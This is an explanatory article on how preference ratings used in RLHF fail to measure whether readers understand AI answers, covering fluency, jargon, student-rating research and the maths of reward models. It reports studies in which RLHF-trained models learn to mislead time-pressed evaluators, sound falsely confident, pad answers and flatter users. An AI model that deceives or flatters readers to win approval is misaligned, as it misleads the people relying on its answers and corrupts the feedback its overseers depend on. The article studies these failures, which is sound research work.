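# Training AI models to be understood by users rather than only rated well

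## What a rating records and what understanding requires

Developers train the large language models behind AI chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude partly on human ratings. People read answers and say which they prefer, and training then makes the preferred kind more common. A rating records how good an answer seemed to someone who had just read it. The standard training methods do not measure whether that person could then explain the answer, apply it to a new case or spot a mistake in it. The difference between liking an answer and understanding it matters most when people act on the answer, such as when a patient combines two medicines on a chatbot's advice.

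### Training on what people prefer

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model a great deal of knowledge but does not train it to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A large model that had only been pretrained gave George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant breeding. A model with further training gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped.

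That further training is called post-training, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applied RLHF to its model GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second language model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, which is higher for answers the contractors would probably prefer. Finally, GPT-3 answered some 31,000 further prompts. The reward model, rather than a person, scored these answers, and a learning algorithm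 adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

The method worked well by its own measure, as contractors preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, the trained models made up facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. So ratings do carry information about things readers want.

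The ratings don't measure what a reader learned. When the contractors assessed answers in detail, they gave an overall quality score from 1 to 7 and marked eleven yes-or-no items on matters such as ignored instructions, invented facts and harmful advice, but no item tested anyone's knowledge after reading. The contractors also weren't the customers who had typed the prompts, a mismatch that Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, so the data don't record whether the person who asked understood the reply.

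Even as a record of preference, a rating can be hard to interpret. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Some raters also make up a preference on the spot, and a change of wording or order can shift it. When the team removed the least consistent raters from a dataset of harm judgements, the majority verdict flipped on 18.6% of the prompts. They accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. A garbled explanation will therefore usually lose to a clean one, but the choice is harder when both explanations are fluent and only one teaches the reader anything.

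Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person short of time approves of it, and what score the training reward gives it. RLHF directly optimizes only the score and depends on the other two improving with it. None of the three measures comprehension, which is what a reader can correctly state, infer or do because they read the answer.

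### Training on what a program can check

The other main kind of post-training uses no raters. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verification function replaces the reward model. The language model attempts a mathematics problem or a programming task many times. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a typical reason for choosing RLVR. Every training prompt had an unambiguous check, so the developers did not need a reward model and could avoid its noise.

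Many developers use both RLVR and RLHF. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a full training recipe from a team at Amazon. It starts with imitation of good answers, moves to RLVR on reasoning and code, continues through instruction-following and several stages of tool use, and ends with RLHF. The team put RLHF last to limit the model's exposure to the preference reward, which they considered the easiest to game. Developers working on reasoning and agents often skip preference training entirely, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training. It is harder to establish how the leading companies combine the two methods because most published accounts omit details that another team would need, as Chang and colleagues note.

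Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes one source of error, the rater who approves a wrong answer, but it does nothing to make solutions easier to understand. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right answer by steps no one can follow earns as much as a clear one.

### Five things an answer can achieve

A reader can like an answer, believe its claims, read it with little effort, be able to check it, or understand it. A preference rating records whether the reader likes the answer.

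Checking a solution takes two abilities, as defined in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The verifier, which may be a person or a program, must accept correct solutions and reject incorrect ones, including those written to deceive it. A reader who accepts every solution has only the first ability. The paper uses "legibility" for reasoning that is clear and easy to check, and measures it by how accurately people judge solutions under time pressure. This is narrower than the ordinary sense, which also covers being able to follow the text.

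Understanding is comprehension as defined above, and it shows in what the reader can do afterwards. For any two of the five, one can be present without the other, as these invented cases illustrate.

| The reader | but does not | Example |
|---|---|---|
| likes the answer | believe it | A horoscope promises a lucky month. The reader enjoys it and changes no plans. |
| likes the answer | find it easy to read | A photographer struggles through a long technical camera review and gives it top marks. |
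| likes the answer | have a way to check it | A chatbot warmly recommends "the best café in Lisbon" and offers no reasons. |
| likes the answer | understand it | A talk on black holes delights an audience that cannot say afterwards what an event horizon is. |
| believes the answer | find it easy to read | A tenant accepts a dense account of a lease because a lawyer wrote it. |
| believes the answer | have a way to check it | A driver takes a mechanic's word that the gearbox is failing. |
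| believes the answer | understand it | A reader accepts, correctly, that the Earth's distance from the Sun does not cause the seasons, and can give no reason except that the chatbot wrote it. |
| finds the answer easy to read | have a way to check it | "Experts agree that this supplement is safe" is a simple sentence that names no expert and no evidence. |
| finds the answer easy to read | understand it | A reader glides through a paragraph on inflation and cannot work out what a 3% rate does to £100 of savings. |
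| can check the answer | understand it | A calculator confirms that 8,051 is 83 × 97. The reader still has no idea how to factor the next number. |

*The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) reports some of these gaps in people's ratings of machine-written explanations of why a system had recommended something to them. Longer explanations tended to get higher ratings (a rank correlation of 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match), though this doesn't show whether people liked the length itself or other merits of the longer texts. Explanations tended to get lower ratings when they were easier to read by the Flesch Reading Ease formula, which counts short words and short sentences as easy. The raters also slightly favoured explanations whose account of the user's tastes and of the system's workings could not have been factually correct.

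Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes per item to judge whether a model's answers were correct. After RLHF, people approved of the answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the task, but the answers were barely more accurate. People also accepted wrong answers more often than before. The models were small by present standards, but the training pipeline was ordinary and included no instruction to deceive.

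On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct after several independently written checking programs had accepted it. They ended by looking forward to the work that will explain the proof's new ideas. Eight days after the release, Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that mathematicians were still trying to understand it and that Alpöge had published no explanatory paper. The proof has been checked more thoroughly than any human referee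 could manage, so mathematicians have excellent grounds for believing the result, but they don't yet have the understanding they usually want from a proof.

The mathematician Terence Tao had warned of this situation three months earlier in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). He also describes a subtler failure, in which the text is pleasant to read but the reader learns little. Human authors tend to leave marks where they found the work difficult, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful intermediate step, which show the reader where to slow down. Heavy polishing by AI can remove these marks, so that routine and difficult steps look equally simple and the result is "easy to read and hard to learn from". This is an expert's observation, and no one has yet measured the effect in mathematics, but it gives a concrete reason why smoother prose might teach less.

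### Comprehension gain

To reward understanding, a developer first needs a number for it. The simplest is comprehension gain:

comprehension gain = mean test score after reading the answer − mean test score without reading it

The gain is the mean test score of readers who saw the answer minus the mean score of comparable readers who did not, on questions about the answer's subject. Subtracting removes the effect of prior knowledge and lucky guesses, since people who know nothing still average 25% on a test with four options per question. The gain can be negative if an answer gives readers a misconception. It also depends on the readers and the questions. A pharmacist who would score 95% without help can gain at most five points from any answer about medicines, and answers that contain a sentence will score well on a quiz that only asks readers to repeat it.

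An invented example shows how much the choice of reward can matter. A patient takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. Answer A is sympathetic and neatly laid out. It warns that the two drugs interact badly and suggests calling the pharmacist. Answer B is longer and drier. It explains that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach lining and also hampers platelets, the blood cells that help form clots, so bleeding becomes both more likely and harder to stop. It adds that naproxen, another common painkiller, carries the same risk, and that black stools can be a sign of bleeding and need urgent care. Everything in both answers is true. The quiz includes questions such as whether switching to naproxen would solve the problem.

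| Invented figures | Mean rating out of 5 | Quiz score without reading | Quiz score after reading | Comprehension gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4.5 | 40% | 45% | 5 points |
| Answer B | 3.9 | 40% | 70% | 30 points |

Suppose the model starts out giving A and B equally often, and the reward model predicts ratings perfectly. The average reward is 4.2, with A 0.3 above it and B 0.3 below. Reinforcement learning makes above-average answers more frequent and below-average ones rarer, so over many rounds the model shifts to giving mostly A. If the reward is comprehension gain instead, the average is 17.5 points, with B 12.5 above it and A 12.5 below, so the same procedure leads the model to give mostly B. Readers score 45% on the quiz after reading A and 70% after reading B.

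The reward model in this example correctly reflects raters' preference for A, so a more accurate one would not help. A developer could add the two scores, but would then have to decide how many rating points a quiz point is worth. B's quiz gain is 25 points higher and its rating is 0.6 lower, so B scores higher overall if each quiz point counts for more than 0.024 rating points. Any such weighting needs quiz scores from readers, which a dataset of preference ratings does not contain.

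## Why people rate highly explanations they have not understood

Psychologists and education researchers have compared people's sense of understanding with their performance for decades, and have found that the two often differ. Most of this research used explanations that people wrote or spoke, rather than the output of language models. A smooth delivery or an impressive technical term can raise an explanation's rating without teaching the reader anything more. Developers therefore need to quiz readers to measure how much they have learned, because ratings don't reliably show it.

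### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to believe that they understand everyday devices better than they do, and many find this out only when they try to explain one. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items such as a zip and a can opener. Next they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's account. They rated their understanding lower after trying to explain the items than before.

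Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, film plots, or procedures such as cooking pasta. This suggests that the error is more specific than general overconfidence. People usually notice at once when they have forgotten a capital, but someone who knows that pulling the slider closes a zip has part of an explanation and can easily mistake it for the whole.

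Researchers disagree about why people rate their own understanding lower after trying to explain something. On the usual account, writing an explanation exposes the gaps in what a person knows about that item. But in all three experiments in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who tried to explain how a zip works also reported knowing less about how snow forms. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* raises another possibility, that people at first take "How does this work?" to be about operating the device, which they can explain. Rozenblit and Keil trained participants to use the rating scale, which should have limited that misreading but may not have prevented it.

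All three accounts imply that the rating people give before explaining a mechanism is a poor guide to whether they can explain it. They differ on how far to trust the rating people give afterwards. If explaining how a zip works also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand snow, then asking raters to explain an answer before scoring it might lower every score without showing which answer taught them least.

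Rozenblit and Keil studied things people thought they already knew. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* extends the idea to new explanations: a learner who has followed what happens in a video may assume they also know why. A chatbot may add to the problem. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may count as their own any knowledge they can easily get from a search engine or an AI.

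### Ease mistaken for learning

When people cannot inspect their own understanding directly, they have to judge it by other signs, such as how easily they take in the information. Psychologists call this ease "processing fluency". It affects judgements of both learning and truth. People take in a statement more easily when they have met it before, and they tend to rate it as more likely to be true.

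*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier laboratory experiment in which students watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who avoided eye contact, spoke unclearly and lacked flow. Students who saw the awkward lecturer thought they would remember less, but both groups recalled the same amount.

Polish did no harm in that experiment, but students learned less from the smoother class in the one that Deslauriers and colleagues ran themselves. They randomly assigned 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard to two rooms for two consecutive classes. In the first class, on objects at rest, one room had a lecture and the other had active teaching. The rooms swapped methods for the second class, on fluids, so every student experienced both.

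Both methods used the same slides, handouts and worked solutions. In the lecture, the instructor solved each problem while students listened and filled in the answers. In the active class, students first tried the problem in small groups, and then the instructor gave the same solution. At the end of each class, students rated statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class". They then took a 12-question test that a team member had written without seeing the teaching materials.

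Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their own learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. Differences of that size would move a student from the middle of the lecture group up to about the 68th percentile on the test and down to about the 29th on the feeling of having learned. An administrator who chose between the two methods by asking students how much they had learned would choose the lecture, from which they learned less.

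The team interviewed 17 of the students to find out why. Fifteen found the active class disjointed compared with the lecture, 14 described frustration or confusion, and all but one found the lecture more enjoyable and easier to follow. In the survey, students who agreed more strongly that the instructor was effective also felt that they had learned more. Once the analysis included this opinion, the type of class no longer predicted the feeling of learning. Deslauriers and colleagues treat the opinion as a measure of fluency, because students in further interviews took the question to be about clarity, organisation and flow. This evidence is weaker than the main experiment's, because a student who likes a class may rate everything about it more highly.

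The result is not a reason to write clumsy prose. The active class gave students problems to attempt, which a badly written answer does not, and students in the earlier experiment learned no more from the awkward lecturer than from the fluent one. Students also took the test straight after each class, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage lasted.

### Jargon that seems to fill a gap

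Technical vocabulary raises the ratings of some explanations, so ease is not the only thing that affects ratings. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) investigated when jargon raises ratings in nine experiments with 6,698 people, reported in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*.

The first experiment used circular explanations, which only restate the thing to be explained. One question was why some sweets give off sparks when crushed, and the circular answer was that crushing them can result in visible light. A second version added jargon about colliding "charged leptons" and electromagnetic waves. A third replaced plain words with jargon without changing the length. Readers rated how satisfying and how comprehensible each text was from 1 to 7. Two further experiments repeated the comparison with explanations that gave part of the mechanism and with ones that gave every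 main step.

| Explanation | Satisfaction with the plain version | Change in satisfaction: jargon added | Change in satisfaction: jargon replaces plain words | Change in comprehensibility: jargon added | Change in comprehensibility: jargon replaces plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | 2.81 | +0.68 | +0.40 | −0.10 | −0.48 |
| Partial | 3.91 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
| Complete | 4.40 | −0.08 | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

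When jargon replaced plain words, readers found only the circular explanations more satisfying, even though they also found them less comprehensible. (The changes of 0.10 or less in the table are too small to distinguish from chance.) Jargon closed a little under half of the gap in satisfaction between circular and complete explanations in plain words. It raised the circular ones to about 3.5, still well below the 4.4 of the complete ones. So these readers could tell a good explanation from an empty one when the difference was large.

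Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. In later experiments, readers reported fewer gaps in a circular explanation when it contained jargon, and this statistically accounted for part of the rise in satisfaction in one experiment and all of it in two others. In those two, the researchers invented the jargon, for example by scrambling "hydrolysis" into "dryholysis". Readers could not have learned anything from such words, yet the words still made the explanations more satisfying, including when 1,012 people read them as social media posts.

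Another possible reason is that jargon makes the writer sound like an expert. Jargon did this for both complete and circular explanations, but it raised satisfaction only with the circular ones, so perceived expertise can't fully explain the higher ratings.

Two interventions weakened the effect. In one experiment, readers had to answer a follow-up question whose answer appeared only in the complete explanation, such as how dangerous chemicals change the way cells replicate. In the other, they wrote their own explanation. In both, jargon still made circular explanations more satisfying, but by about half a point on the seven-point scale instead of about one point.

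Readers who had seen jargon also expected to write better explanations themselves. Among 374 participants whose explanations passed a quality check, only 22% of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any. Another 421 people then rated the explanations. When writers had left out the jargon they read, their expectations before writing barely correlated with these ratings (0.06). Their expectations after writing correlated slightly better, but still weakly (0.16).

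Readers rated comprehensibility themselves, so the experiments show that satisfaction and the feeling of understanding can move in opposite directions, but they don't show what anyone learned. Cruz and Lombrozo resist calling the readers irrational. An unfamiliar term may be a fair sign that some expert has the missing explanation, which is useful to someone deciding whether to consult one. In several of the experiments, jargon made people keener to do so.

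### Student ratings and exam results

Universities have the longest record of using ratings to judge explanations. Nearly all colleges in North America ask students to rate their teachers, and many use the ratings to help decide pay and promotion. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) examined whether students learn more from the teachers they rate highly.

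The best available studies compare groups of students who take the same course in parallel, with different teachers but the same final exam. If ratings follow learning, groups that give their teachers higher average ratings should also have higher average exam scores. A much-cited 1981 meta-analysis by Peter Cohen pooled 68 such studies and found a correlation of 0.43, which many universities and handbooks took as proof that ratings measure good teaching.

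Uttl and colleagues found that the figure depended heavily on very small studies. Cohen had given a study with five sections the same weight as one with dozens. With five sections, a correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant, compared with 0.36 for 30 sections. Journals are more likely to publish significant results, so published small studies tend to overstate the correlation. Their results also vary widely. Two 1953 studies by the same researcher, each with five sections, gave correlations of 0.89 and −0.80. When Uttl and colleagues kept only the studies in Cohen's data with at least 30 sections, the correlation fell to 0.27. The same step reduced the average in a 2009 meta-analysis from 0.33 to −0.02.

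They then ran a new meta-analysis of all the studies they could find. The average correlation was 0.23 before correcting for small studies, but they found no significant relationship after the correction. The largest study, with 190 sections of a microeconomics course, had a correlation of 0.04.

Defenders of student ratings reply that this conclusion depends on how one defines effective teaching, since a teacher may do valuable things that a common exam doesn't measure. According to one teaching handbook, for example, students of highly rated teachers are more inclined to pursue the subject later. This reply gives some support to using ratings to judge teachers, but not to using them in place of a test, because it implies that ratings and exam scores measure different things.

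The phrase "not related" in the paper's subtitle is nevertheless a stronger claim than some of the evidence supports. The corrected correlation for Cohen's own data is still 0.27, which is unlikely to be due to chance. It would mean that ratings account for about 7% of the variation in exam results between sections. Students also chose their own sections in most of the studies, so differences between the students may have obscured any relationship.

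### Empty and useful explanations compared

A student rating a teacher may be thinking of the teacher's humour, the grading or the time of the class. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a more controlled test. People did the same task with the same software, and only the explanations differed.

Participants chose when hypothetical Americans should start drawing Social Security, the state retirement benefit. People can start at any age from 62 to 70, and starting later brings larger monthly payments for fewer years. Participants saw each person's marital status, current age, lifespan and basic benefit level, and tried to pick the age that would yield the most money overall. They practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. They then completed ten test cases without explanations and could earn a cash bonus for accuracy.

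The researchers divided 189 people into three equal groups. One group got no explanations during practice. Another got what the researchers call placebic explanations, which sound like reasons but contain nothing new. People in this group were told, for example, that filing at 70 would produce the most benefits in the long run for a particular individual. The third got actionable explanations, which gave a reason people could reuse, such as that a person had a long lifespan and so should file later to increase their monthly payments.

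| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test, in years |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Empty (placebic) | 3.05 |
| Useful (actionable) | 2.52 |

The group with useful explanations made smaller errors than the group with empty ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0025). The difference in error between useful explanations and none fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.073), but the group with useful explanations earned larger bonuses. The bonus shrank by a quarter of its maximum for each year of error, so it rewarded answers that were nearly right and treated all answers off by four years or more the same. Empty explanations gave no advantage over none on either measure.

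People were about equally satisfied with the software agent whether its explanations were empty or useful. The two average ratings matched to within half a point on a seven-point scale, though the result only just passed the test for equivalence (p = 0.048). People who read useful explanations gave somewhat higher scores for how well the practice had prepared them and how much the explanations had helped, but with 63 people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows only that a general question about satisfaction with the agent did not separate empty explanations from useful ones. More specific questions might do so in a larger study.

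People were also about as satisfied with the practice session when they got empty explanations as when they got none. Shymanski and colleagues had predicted that empty explanations would please people more, reasoning that any explanation looks like an effort to help.

### When ratings do track understanding

Participants in the Social Security experiment filled in the survey after the test, when they had seen their error on every choice. Those who had made smaller errors gave higher ratings to the practice session (a correlation of 0.39 between rating and accuracy) and to the help they got from the explanations (0.32). Satisfaction with the agent had almost no relation to accuracy (0.07). The wording of the questions probably matters, because the practice questions asked whether the session had prepared people for the test, which they could now judge from experience, while the agent questions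 asked whether they had enjoyed working with it.

Using the information made readers' judgements more accurate in other experiments too. Cruz and Lombrozo's readers got better at predicting how others would rate their explanations after writing the explanations out. Shymanski and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment on explanations of an AI system's decisions, in which people lowered their estimates of their own understanding after taking a test. Deslauriers and colleagues recommend an early exam so that students can find out how much they have learned before they turn against a method that feels hard.

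Prior knowledge also helps people judge how much they have learned. In the physics experiment, the feeling of learning matched test scores better among students who had known more mechanics at the start. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar subject usually lacks this knowledge and has little to go on except how the answer reads.

These findings are a reason to ask people for ratings after they have acted on an answer, and to ask what it enabled them to do. But asking later solves only part of the problem. A training reward has to be higher for better answers, and the later ratings in the Social Security experiment were more closely related to how well people had done on the test than to which explanations they had read. A quick learner who got empty explanations could do well on the test and credit the explanations.

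## How preference training rewards confidence and persuasion without comprehension

One rater who gives a high mark to a polished but empty explanation does little harm, but preference training uses many thousands of such marks. It fits a reward model to them, then trains the language model on the reward model's scores. The equations for these two steps show how a modest preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model, even when the preferred answers teach less.

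### From choices to scores

A reward model has to turn choices between answers into numbers. The standard method uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, write it as follows, where R is the reward model's score for an answer and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

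The predicted chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, R(A) − R(B), and equals 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). A gap of 0 means a 50% chance that the rater picks A, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If raters pick a confidently worded answer over a hedged one in 73 of 100 otherwise similar pairs, the best-fitting reward model will score the confident answer about 1 point higher.

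The scores therefore depend on how often raters prefer an answer, regardless of why they prefer it or how much that reason matters. Suppose 90% of raters prefer the neater of two layouts. The neater answer then scores 2.2 higher. Now suppose one of two answers contains a serious error, which 10% of raters notice while the rest choose at random. The correct answer wins 55% of the comparisons and scores only 0.2 higher. In this invented example, a neat layout adds about eleven times as much to the score as being correct.

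### From scores to a changed model

Developers next train the language model on these scores, with the penalty for drifting described earlier. They maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, original model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(new probability / original probability). The number β sets the price of moving. The solution is

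new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(R/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

To see why, let π₀ be the original model and π\* be this solution, which rearranges to R = β log(π\*/π₀) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective for any candidate model π cancels the terms in π₀ and leaves β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*). The first term is the same for every candidate. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two models match, so the best candidate is π\*. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the same relation in reverse for direct preference optimisation, which trains on the raters' choices without a separate reward model and uses the ratio of new to original probability as the reward.

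Take two styles of answer that start out equally likely. The confident one scores 1 higher than the hedged one, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of the confident style by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. Its probability rises from 50% to 7.4/8.4, which is about 88%. Raters preferred the confident style 73% of the time, and the trained model uses it 88% of the time. Other values of β give other results:

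| Raters who prefer the confident style | Score gap | Share of confident answers after training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 65% | 0.62 | 65% | 78% | 99.8% |
| 73% | 1.0 | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% |

When β is 1, the trained model uses each style as often as raters chose it. Any smaller value exaggerates their preference. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 in their standard runs. Training in practice usually stops before it reaches the mathematical optimum, so the table shows what training pushes models toward, not what a particular model will do.

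Raters also notice some errors, and the same equation covers that case. Suppose that a correct answer earns 0.5 more than a wrong one, a confident answer earns 1 more than a hedged one, and the model starts with equal numbers of all four combinations. With β at 0.5, the result is:

| Kind of answer (invented example) | Reward | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 1.5 | 25% | 64% |
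| Confident and wrong | 1.0 | 25% | 24% |
| Hedged and right | 0.5 | 25% | 9% |
| Hedged and wrong | 0 | 25% | 3% |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 73% with training, but the share of wrong answers that are confident also rises, from half to 88%. A developer who measures only accuracy would miss the second change and call the training a success. Readers who look things up only when an answer sounds unsure would check half of the wrong answers before training and 12% afterwards.

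Comprehension affects preference training only if it changes the ratings. If two explanations earn the same score but users learn twice as much from one, training does not change how often the model produces that one relative to the other.

### Sounding sure

Researchers documented most of the known biases in 2023 and 2024, on models that have since been replaced. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) asked one group of online workers to rate the overall quality of AI outputs from 1 to 5 and another group to mark specific errors. Refusals to answer lowered the quality rating most, much more than factual errors did.

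The team then gave the models hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively, as if they knew the topic well, or cautiously, as if they did not. How assertive an output sounded correlated strongly with its quality rating (0.68). This doesn't prove that tone raised the ratings, since better answers may also sound surer. Stronger evidence comes from the three researchers' own careful check of a sample of outputs, which found that the workers had missed factual errors throughout, and more of them in assertive text. The workers also reported more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in outputs with no instruction about tone, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

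In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four preference datasets for phrases that express doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe it's...") or emphatic certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's..."). Doubtful phrases appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). The raters mildly disfavoured doubt but did not favour emphatic certainty, and statements with neither did best.

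A reward model trained on those datasets showed the same order with much larger differences. It gave average scores of 4.03 to plain statements, 0.82 to emphatic ones and −1.86 to doubtful ones. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the gap between plain and doubtful corresponds to a 99.7% chance that a rater picks the plain statement, a far stronger preference than any in the human choices. However, the test was artificial because Zhou and colleagues gave the reward model only the opening of each answer, such as "I think it's".

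Readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of an AI agent's answer to a hard trivia question and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was plain or emphatic, and looked it up about 90% of the time when the opening was doubtful. In a longer game, an agent gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Its tone matched its accuracy again in the last 30 rounds, but players made the right decision only 86% of the time. Players who had instead seen five needlessly doubtful answers made the right decision 98% of the time. Each group had 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference suggests that false confidence harms people's later decisions more than false doubt does.

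Leng and colleagues tested how stated confidence affects the scores reward models give. They took answers from a standard test set that pairs better answers with worse ones, and added a confidence score to each, drawn at random from either a high range (7 to 10) or a low one (0 to 3). Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently rated the copy with the higher confidence score above the other, even when the test set listed that answer as the worse one in its pair. The team also found that language models' stated confidence ranged over much of a ten-point scale before preference training but mostly stayed near the top afterward.

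High stated confidence is less of a problem if accuracy rises with it, and the results on this are mixed. Leng and colleagues found that after preference training, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters went from 55% to 74% correct on school mathematics problems when it reasoned step by step, and the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy shrank from 44 points to 26. For a second model, Mistral 7B, the gap barely changed on most tests. Preference training therefore does not always make calibration worse, but it rewards stated confidence whether or not the answer justifies it. When the researchers retrained a reward model on examples in which high confidence was preferred only for good answers, it began to prefer the low-confidence copies of bad answers.

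### Length as a stand-in for quality

Singhal and colleagues estimated how much of the gain from preference training came from longer answers. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three datasets. In one, WebGPT, people had chosen between long answers to general questions. After training on it, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words and word fragments). The team then compared scores before and after training among answers of similar length. Scores rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 when length was similar, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That share was 27% for a dataset of conversations and 53% for one of technical questions.

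The researchers then removed the reward model and rewarded answers only for coming close to a target length. On the WebGPT questions, judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary preference training. The results on the other two datasets were just as close. The judges were language models standing in for people, and they may also have favoured longer answers.

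Length alone can't fully explain this result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons on the same questions. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty, which penalizes drifting from the starting model, discouraged repetitive padding, so the model reached the target length with more descriptive text. Longer answers can be better, but the concern is that the reward scores padding as highly as substance and only the KL penalty discourages it.

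### Recent measurements

Work from 2025 and 2026 finds many of the same biases and suggests that raters are only partly to blame. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, or vagueness. One pair included a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure and a version that used the phrase "hemodynamic homeostasis". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and four reward models scored the same pairs.

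The reward models favoured answers with more of these features (an average correlation of 0.36), while people slightly preferred answers with fewer (−0.12). Across all the features, the models' preferences conflicted with the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The two disagreed most often on jargon and vagueness, in more than half of the pairs. Lists were the exception, because both people and reward models favoured answers that used them.

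The likely explanation is in the data used to train these reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, raters had picked it 54.4% of the time. Technical terms often come with real expertise in everyday answers, so a reward model trained only on which answer won can learn to reward the terms themselves. When Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon and changed little else, people favoured it far less than the reward models did. This fits Cruz and Lombrozo's finding that jargon made explanations more satisfying only when they were empty. By the formula above, even a 54.4% preference would raise the share of answers with jargon from 50% to 85% at a β of 0.1.

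Three recent works suggest that the problem persists. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest preference for longer answers in a widely used dataset from Anthropic, and a slight one for a positive tone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists wordiness and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, among the faults that RLHF can amplify. Correcting these faults one at a time may not be enough. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models typically rely on several correlated features, so correcting for one shifts the training pressure to others. The equation shows how. If a developer removes the reward for length, training still multiplies the odds of every other feature that earns a higher score, including agreement with what the user already believes.

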